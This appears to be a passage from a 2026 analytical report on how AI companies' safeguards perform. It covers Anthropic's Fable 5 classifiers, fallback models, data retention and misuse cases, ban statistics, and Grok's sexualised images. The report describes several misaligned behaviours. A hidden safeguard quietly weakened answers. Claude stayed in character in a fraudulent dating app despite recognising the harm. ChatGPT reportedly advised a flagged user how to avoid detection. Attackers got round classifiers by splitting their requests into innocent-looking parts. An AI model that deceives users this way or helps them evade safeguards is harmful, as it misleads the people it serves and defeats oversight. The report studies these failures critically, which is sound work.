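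The same article cites Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic removed both figures when it rewrote the section two days after the launch. Although the estimated share of all traffic is small, the safeguard could affect a large share of some customers' work. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all requests, about 3% of their requests would have received deliberately weakened answers.

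A hidden safeguard can mislead researchers in a way that a visible block can't. If Fable 5 wrote poor code for a new training method, a researcher could not tell whether the method was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The researcher might then abandon a good idea or publish a false result. AI safety researchers were also at risk, because some train models to study how dangerous behaviour arises, and their requests can look much like a competitor's.

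In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert considers this hidden restriction the damaging part. He finds the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but thinks Anthropic is within its rights to use them and consistent in doing so.

Anthropic reversed the policy by 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, users would see this every time, and API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

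People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said that hiding its safeguard let the company aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few false positives. But users can't report a hidden safeguard's false positives, because they don't know when they have met one. Anthropic would have had to find these mistakes itself, and customers would have had to trust its count.

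The revised system card says the classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. It does not estimate how much traffic the visible version affects. By Anthropic's reasoning, the share could exceed 0.03%, because a safeguard that people can probe may need a wider margin.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Misuse detection also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic retains all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which overrides some businesses' contracts under which it would store nothing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said it would not train its models on the data.

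Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the stated purposes of storing conversations as catching new kinds of attack, abuse spread over many requests and new jailbreaks, and reducing false positives. Anthropic needs examples of wrongly blocked requests to correct its classifiers, and stored conversations provide them. Deleting conversations immediately would protect privacy but make false alarms harder to fix.

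Forrester notes that Anthropic has published a document describing cases in which it keeps data for longer than thirty days. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients strict confidentiality may be unable to accept either retention period, in which case the safeguards prevent it from using the model at all. Counts of blocked requests don't include these customers because they never sign up.

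Forrester also observes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggests that safety monitoring and possible government access are now related concerns. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, and giving officials a model to test is very different from giving them customers' conversations.

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 in September as a response to customers' complaints, including about data retention (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company introduced safeguards for businesses that it says can protect data as effectively as storing nothing, while still letting it act against misuse. If the safeguards work, they would remove much of this burden.

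With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI let customers keep zero data retention, but they faced more blocks. Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 in June to accept both data storage and blocks.

### Fallback and trusted access

A false alarm inconveniences users much less when their request goes to a fallback model than when it is refused. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that critics compared Fable with the wrong alternative. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public, so users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. Anyone who disliked the new conditions could also keep using Opus 4.8.

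This is a good answer to someone who occasionally asks questions about biology. It is less convincing to a developer whose agent stops because the API does not fall back by default, or to a customer who needs Fable for the tasks it won't do. It also leaves out the option of releasing Fable somewhat later with fewer false alarms.

Fallback also creates a security risk. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent will follow them. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its normal safeguards on. Paddo reports that in the hardest coding test, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through one of those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback model.

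The classifier was sending suspicious requests to a model that attackers could manipulate more easily. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with fallback did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 in alignment tests, because the older models it fell back to answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. These tests contained many attacks, so ordinary users would see far fewer fallbacks. The comparison between models is also imperfect, since the requests that triggered the classifier may have been harder to handle safely. If a company's agents read untrusted documents, however, a false alarm could make those agents easier to manipulate, as well as slightly worsening their answers.

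Trusted access works better for people who need the blocked capabilities every day. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

Anthropic's access programmes for life sciences and security started after the blocks did, so legitimate users had to wait. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and admitted only American organisations. The security programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic recommended Opus 5 for security work that was blocked on Fable. By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

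Verification also produces errors. A biologist in a country that the programme doesn't cover remains blocked even if their work is harmless. An approved organisation may employ someone who misuses the access, and this risk grows if approval covers everyone there. A second Hacker News commenter claimed that the security programme relaxes safeguards for whole organisations rather than individual users.

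Trusted access will also make later false-alarm figures harder to interpret. The people who join are the ones the classifiers blocked most often. If many of them move from Fable to Mythos, the share of blocked requests on Fable will fall even if Anthropic doesn't change its classifiers.

### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

OpenAI's safeguards have also produced false alarms that affect more than the flagged request. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI began moving users who looked suspicious to a less capable model. A programmer flagged by mistake could lose the better model even for requests that had nothing to do with hacking. A false-alarm rate per request would leave out most of that disruption. The useful figures would be how many users OpenAI moved, how long they stayed on the weaker model and how many of them turned out to be harmless.

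Cunningham and colleagues mention OpenAI's two-stage biology filter as a comparable design, but their paper gives no error rates for it.

For Google and Microsoft, a single block rate would mix customers with very different settings. A low rate for Gemini's adjustable filters could simply mean that few developers had turned them on. A rate for Azure customers who kept the default filters would be easier to interpret, but readers would learn little from it about how often a classifier for hacking or biology blocks legitimate work.

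## Reported misuse of AI products that had safeguards

In several of the serious misuse cases that became public in 2026, an AI company's safeguards blocked some requests or raised an alarm, but the user continued with a new account, another company's model or less conspicuous requests. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada is better documented by outside sources, including lawsuits and press investigations, and there is also a letter from OpenAI to the Canadian government.

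The table sorts six incidents by how the safeguards performed. The sorting involves some judgement, because Anthropic rarely states which safeguard fired first.

| Incident | Was there a classifier, and did it fire? | What the company did | Would a complete block have changed the outcome? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Probably no blocking classifier on some of the models | Banned accounts, worked with victims and authorities | Probably fewer victims | Not covered |
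| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | None that could see the deception | Banned accounts, alerted other companies | Probably little, since other models could play the personas | Not covered |
| Rocket guidance software in Yemen | Safeguards blocked many requests | Banned accounts, shared intelligence | Probably a delay | Bypassed |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Yes, it flagged the account eight months earlier | Banned the account, did not tell police | Probably not, though a police warning might have | Flagged without effective follow-up |
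| Research on a more dangerous chikungunya virus | Yes, it blocked every related exchange | Banned accounts, told other labs and authorities | The block held, but the research continued | Detected and stopped, on Claude only |
| Fake news sites for paying clients | Detection systems, no reported block | Banned the account | Probably little, since few people read the sites | Detected and stopped |

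### Misuse that the classifiers did not cover

ShinyHunters is a hacking collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

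All the hackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. At least one of these, Opus 4.6, had no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity, which means many of the requests probably did not go through a classifier that could block them. Anthropic does not say which versions the affiliates used or what first alerted its investigators.

A block would probably have reduced the number of victims. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and AI let the hackers work faster and at greater volume. One breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. Without Claude, the affiliates would have had to do more by hand or find another model. Switching might not have been hard, because anyone can download software that runs AI agents for hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored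 group carrying out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found every class of attacker it investigated working the same way, including a lone activist.

The affiliates also stole API keys, the credentials that companies use to send requests to Claude. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic can ban a hacker's own account, but requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from its legitimate owner. A classifier helps here because it assesses the request regardless of whose key was used. It helps less if the key belongs to a customer with relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic reports that some groups now try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes.

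Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly limit what they will do for an attacker. This is some evidence that the classifiers worked, but the models' limited availability weakens it. Because of its June launch and suspension, Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the 274 days the report covers, and Mythos was open only to selected organisations. Hackers with a working set-up on Opus also had little reason to switch. For example, a Russian-speaking espionage group had built a system in which AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

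Classifiers that read one conversation at a time cannot detect some misuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people, but told customers that everyone was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

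Blocking Claude would probably have delayed the studio somewhat. It already used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures, and romantic small talk does not require an especially capable model.

### Requests that got past the safeguards

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. The group ran several copies of Claude at once in place of a team of human engineers, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, because the group hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session showed the whole project.

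The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban could not undo all the help the group had received.

If the safeguards had blocked all of the group's requests, it would have needed human engineers or another model. Anthropic's account suggests that this would have slowed the group down, because it had handed its software work to Claude. How much depends on how other models would have responded to the same requests, and Anthropic reports no comparison with them. The company has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which suggests that its earlier coverage of conventional weapons was limited.

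An AI product can refuse most openly malicious requests and still be misused. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten such requests, but the user still obtained a working set of surveillance tools, including a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, by breaking the work into parts that looked like ordinary programming. A test that scores each request separately would count the nine refusals as successes and would probably label most of the later requests harmless.

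### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. According to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning".

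OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). After the flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its policy then required. She later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for recognising banned users who return.

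The classifier did the difficult job of picking out one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, eight months in advance. The failures came afterwards, when OpenAI decided not to tell the police and then did not notice that she had returned.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how it made the first of those decisions. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the team in charge of public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. Victims' families and people who were at the school had filed 37 lawsuits by September,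 according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026).

The shooter may also have bypassed the safeguards on her second account. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones article, which does not describe its sources. According to that article, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag and discussed a shooting on a college campus with her after first declining to. If this is accurate, the case belongs in two categories, because the safeguards flagged her first account but failed on the second.

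Blocking ChatGPT's answers would probably not have prevented the attack. The public accounts do not show that the shooter depended on anything it told her, although the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. A warning to the police had a better chance of preventing it. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, alleging that a warning could have prevented the shooting (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Whether it would have depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025 and what the law would have let them do. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

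O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for police referrals, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would refer the same account today. In March, Canada's AI minister also asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

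With looser criteria, most of the people reported to the police could be harmless, because so few users are planning an attack (the base-rate problem). MobileSyrup quotes Kwon as saying that more than a billion people use OpenAI's tools responsibly. Suppose that 100 people out of a billion are planning an attack, and that OpenAI's reviewers flag all of them along with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive about 10,100 names, and 99% of those people would be harmless. The police might still want the list, but each wrong name could send officers to the home of someone who was venting or writing a crime novel. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues that Canada should demand more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

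### Detected and stopped, at least on Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked all exchanges related to a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed that a military institute make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Because of the subject and the institute, Anthropic's investigators also looked into where the request had come from.

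One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers knew that customers disliked being blocked, so they built their own fallback, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, this one gave blocked users a more permissive model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform began sending biology questions to other models from the start. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. The classifier worked as intended on the requests it recognised, but Anthropic did not stop the project. The project may not have been harmful, since Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar experiments can help with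 vaccines.

A second biology case is better evidence that classifiers reduce uplift. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the researcher used only these models because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work, and it judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help. But it doesn't describe the researcher trying a stronger model and being blocked, and people also choose small models because they are cheap.

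In two further cases, scientists used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the classifier let nearly everything through. Anthropic had intended this, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules that could become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harms, and that the most capable biology models should be available only through trusted access.

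In the sixth incident, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fake news sites, taking different sides depending on who was paying. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages before Anthropic banned its account. Anthropic says it acted before the network had built a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025 and the ban came in December at the earliest, so the network had already had months to find readers and had mostly failed, as Anthropic notes influence operations often do. The ban may have prevented some later harm, but the network seems to have had few readers by then.

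### What the totals count

Individual cases show how safeguards fail or succeed, but not how often. Readers might look to companies' published totals for that. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic (2025) reports 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. The table's middle row comes from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects such figures and credits them to Anthropic.

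| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. The number of bans can be written as

N = U × m × d

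where U is the number of accounts, m the share of them that break the rules and d the share of rule-breakers that the company catches. Twice as many accounts and four times as much detection would produce an eightfold rise with no change in how people behave. So would a constant number of accounts, constant detection and eight times as much misuse. Anthropic publishes N but not the other three, so the rise is compatible with a world that is getting more dangerous, a product that is getting more popular or a company that is getting better at catching people.

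Anthropic may also have changed which violations it counts. Its 2025 page describes bans for breaking the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 page adds breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported countries, so the total could include someone who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country. The total also counts accounts rather than people. Anthropic attributes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to just one part of a distillation campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

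Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in each period, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Either Anthropic banned more people by mistake or it became more willing to admit mistakes. The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum count of false positives, since many people who lose an account never appeal.

Only a tiny fraction of bans follow an investigation that outsiders can learn from. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to make attack tools. The proportion could be very different among the hackers Anthropic didn't catch.

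Reports of child sexual abuse material have similar problems. US companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected material in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. About 182,000 reports, roughly an eighth of the total, involved people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

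OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, compared with 15,079 from Anthropic. This gap may not reflect how attractive each company's products are to offenders, because the products differ in their number of users and in what they can do with images, and OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or file. Most of Anthropic's reports (12,614) came from software that matches uploaded files to a list of known abuse images, which requires no judgement about content. A classifier for new images produced 2,018 reports, or about 13%.

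Reports to NCMEC of child sex trafficking, from all kinds of online services, rose by 323% in 2025 because a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC says the figures are now becoming more realistic. The increase does not by itself show that trafficking quadrupled.

### The misuse that nobody reports

Companies can report only the misuse they find, and they choose which cases to publish. Careless people are easier to find. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates left his own server address and several credentials exposed, and Anthropic observes that biologists who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. Anthropic also selects the most notable and novel cases for publication and says they are not typical. The published cases may therefore be more dramatic than ordinary misuse and still leave out the most skilled attackers.

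Outsiders sometimes find misuse that the company's systems missed. A group of investigators told Anthropic about a Russian influence operation that used Claude to write daily content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Unlike the French agency's websites, this operation reached a real audience, over FM radio.

A company may also leave out cases that make it look bad. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, in the same week as O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge. The report's case studies cover scams, online targeting and covert influence. That focus may be innocent, since these reports have always dealt mainly with organised groups. But the public learned about the flagged account from the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI confirmed the story afterwards. Lawsuits and inquests partly correct for such omissions, because plaintiffs can obtain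 documents that a company would not have published. But they begin only after someone has been hurt, so they overrepresent failures.

Prevented attacks are even harder to count. If someone planning a poisoning gives up after the AI refuses to help, the company's records show only a blocked request. Even a confession would not prove that the block prevented a crime, because the person might have lost interest anyway. Threat reports would look much the same whether classifiers had prevented no attacks or hundreds.

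The amount of undetected misuse is easier to estimate, at least in principle. If two independent detection methods find n₁ and n₂ operations, and k operations appear on both lists, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / k

If one detection method finds 100 operations, another finds 80, and 40 are found by both, the estimated total is 200. The two methods together have found 140, which leaves about 60 undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. For AI misuse the estimate would be too low, because someone careful enough to escape one method will often escape the other. Even so, it would be more informative than a list of the operations that were caught. Anthropic could compare several sources of leads. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information.

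### Detection as a reason to keep imperfect classifiers

Developers can respond to these cases by pointing out that a classifier that fails to block a person can still draw attention to them. Anthropic says classifiers, along with tools for analysing large numbers of conversations, helped it detect, investigate and ban the users in an earlier set of cases. In the chikungunya case, too, one blocked grant application led investigators to a platform with dozens of users, and Anthropic warned other AI companies and the authorities about it. If the model had only refused the request, the platform might have gone unnoticed.

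Sharing warnings matters because attackers rarely depend on one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian influence operation that resumed after OpenAI acted against it and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Warning the other companies in time might hinder such a group more than a ban by one company does, although the chikungunya platform recovered even after Anthropic had sent a warning.

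The value of detection also depends on its speed. In the September report, some misuse lasted for weeks. An activist who broke into at least 14 European political and media organisations used stolen API keys for a month, the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the bird flu researcher used Claude for several weeks. But one of the affiliates' break-ins went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Only a block during the conversation could have protected that victim, although an investigation that takes weeks can still protect the same group's later victims.

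## Comparisons of harm before and after safeguards changed

In January 2026, researchers had a rare chance to compare harmful output from xAI's chatbot Grok before and after the company tightened its safeguards. About half of the images in a sample from the end of December showed people in minimal clothing. Two weeks later, the share was below 10%. But xAI had also put image generation behind a paywall between the two measurements, which may explain part of the drop, and Grok's app and website continued to produce sexualised images. The published data on Claude's hacking classifiers don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

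### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok has a public account on X, a social network owned by the same company. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. The image itself causes much of the harm, so a count of images is unusually close to a count of harm. In hacking or biology, a blocked answer is several steps removed from any injury it might have prevented.

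Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. To get this figure, they ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

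The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children.

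The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which are the basis for a widely quoted estimate of 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group did not look at the prompts, so its totals include both altered photos of real people and images that Grok generated from text alone.

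### Separating the filter from the payment wall

Several things changed within a week:

| Date in January 2026 | Event | Most direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | X limits image generation by Grok's public account to paying users | Fewer people can ask |
| 12 | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | Fewer people can ask, in two countries |
| 13–14 | Researchers find under 10% of images show minimal clothing | (Measurement) |
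| 14–15 | X announces a filter on edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Grok refuses more requests |

The European non-profit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images for its baseline study, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. Its follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that this share fell to below 10%. AI Forensics interpreted the drop as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

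X announced its filter at the end of this period or just after it, so the filter can't explain the whole fall unless X switched it on before announcing it. X may well have done so, because NBC News found on the morning of 9 January that the public account had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people.

The number of sexualised images is

H = N × s

where N is the number of all images and s the sexualised share. A payment wall mainly reduces N, and a filter mainly reduces s. Before the wall, paying users made 22% of the images. If they had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, N would have fallen by 78%. A fall in s from 53% to 10% is a reduction of 81%. Together they would leave about 4% of the original number, with the two changes contributing almost equally.

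The paywall could also have changed the share of images showing minimal clothing, because paying users may ask for different things. Suppose this share had always been 10% for paying users and 65% for everyone else. The average would have been 53%, and removing the non-paying users would have lowered it to 10% without any filter. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. AI Forensics recorded which users were verified, so it could settle the question by comparing verified users' images from before and after the paywall.

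A drop in demand could also explain the fall in sexualised images. The number of images rose 14-fold after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, and the accounts contain no mention of a change in safeguards at that time. Interest that rises this suddenly can also fade without any intervention. However, the share of sexualised images was high both in AI Forensics' sample, which ended on 1 January, and in the other group's sample, which ended on 8 January. A collapse within the next five days looks more like the result of a change to the system than a loss of interest. The share of undressing requests that Grok fulfilled would be the best way to test this, but AI Forensics' follow-up gives only the share of images that were sexualised.

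X also never explained what it had built. Its statement refers to "technological measures" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*), which could mean a classifier, new instructions to the model or further training. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that safeguards of some kind reduced public abuse on X, but weaker evidence that classifiers did.

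### What Grok still produced

The restrictions covered only part of the product. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the standalone app still generated images without a subscription after X began requiring one. NBC News found that the app and the Grok tab inside X still produced images of people in underwear without their consent. Users refused by Grok's public account could therefore still get these images for free from the company's other software.

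After X announced the filter, nine journalists tested whether Grok would sexualize clothed photos of themselves and each other (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

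The reporters had not run their prompts before the restrictions, so they can't say how much Grok had changed. They sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This is the clearest comparison between similar products with strong and weak safeguards. It shows that a company can block these requests, though the refusals may have come from the models' training rather than a classifier.

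A filter can also reduce a statistic by more than it reduces harm. Conger and colleagues found that after the change, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (Engadget, 2026) reports another gap. Researchers who counted only images of women in bikinis would have missed both.

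Later evidence also indicates that the problem shrank without disappearing, but it is less precise. NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire* reports that NBC News found dozens of such images on X during a month in spring 2026. That count is not comparable with January's millions, because reporters found the dozens by searching, while the millions are estimates for the entire account. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner said the number of images had fallen but they were still available (FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026)). The commissioner's office judged the companies' response insufficient, and the companies disagreed.

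Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, planned to run its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). A regulator can repeat the same test with accounts it controls, which would help with the problems above. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, gives no test results and makes no finding yet on illegal images. The investigation excludes xAI because of limits in the law (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*).

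Two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed Grok (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Lawsuits like these could force the companies to disclose when each safeguard went live and how many requests it blocked.

### Claude before and after hacking classifiers

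Claude seems well suited to the same kind of comparison. Opus 4.6 had no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 launched with broad ones a few months later. If the classifiers reduced misuse, hackers should have benefited less from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.6, relative to each model's overall use.

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's September threat report whether hacking on Opus fell after Anthropic added blocks there. The report names the exact model version in only some cases, gives no traffic figures by model, and doesn't show whether each intrusion happened before or after Anthropic introduced each classifier.

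Anthropic did find no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. How much this means depends on how many cases to expect. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that Anthropic found 20 hacking operations in the report's 274 days and that Fable carried a tenth of all traffic during the 65 days it was available. If hackers used the models in proportion to traffic and the classifiers had no effect, the expected number on Fable would be

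20 × (65 / 274) × 0.1 ≈ 0.5

and there would be a 62% chance of finding none. If hackers were five times as keen on Fable as other users because of its abilities, the expected number would be 2.4 and the chance of none about 9%. The same zero could be uninformative or fairly persuasive.

Fallback complicates the count further, because any help an attacker gets after a flag comes from Opus 4.8. Counting misuse under the model that wrote the answer would attribute none of that help to Fable, even if attackers were using the Fable product every day. Counting it under the model the user selected would avoid this.

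Better detection can also hide a fall in misuse. If a new classifier cuts the number of hackers from 100 to 60, but its alarms help investigators find 30 instead of 20, reported misuse rises by half while actual misuse falls by 40%.

Anthropic could publish a useful comparison without revealing its detection methods. It would need to use the same tool to search for hacking in stored conversations from before and after each change, and report the results per million sessions. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for flaws in source code that Fable 5 had blocked, so the effect of loosening a safeguard can also be tested. If confirmed attacks did not increase afterwards, the old block had probably prevented few of them. The threat report ends in August, so it cannot show whether they increased.

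### Where blocked users go

A fall on one product is not a fall in total harm, because some blocked users go elsewhere. If a filter blocks B harmful images, the net reduction is

B × (1 − m × k)

where m is the share of blocked requests that users take to another tool and k the number of images they get there for each one they would have got originally. Say that a filter blocks 1,000 images, users take 30% of the requests elsewhere and half of those succeed. The net reduction is 850. But k can exceed 1 if people discover an unfiltered program and start making more images than before.

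None of the Grok studies measured m, but research on 4chan, an anonymous message board, shows that alternatives are easy to find. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analyses 282,154 posts from people who make or discuss sexual images of others without consent. It found that 75% of requests for resources were for tools for independent generation, such as open models and the small add-on files that adapt them. When people run these tools on their own computers, no company's classifier screens their use.

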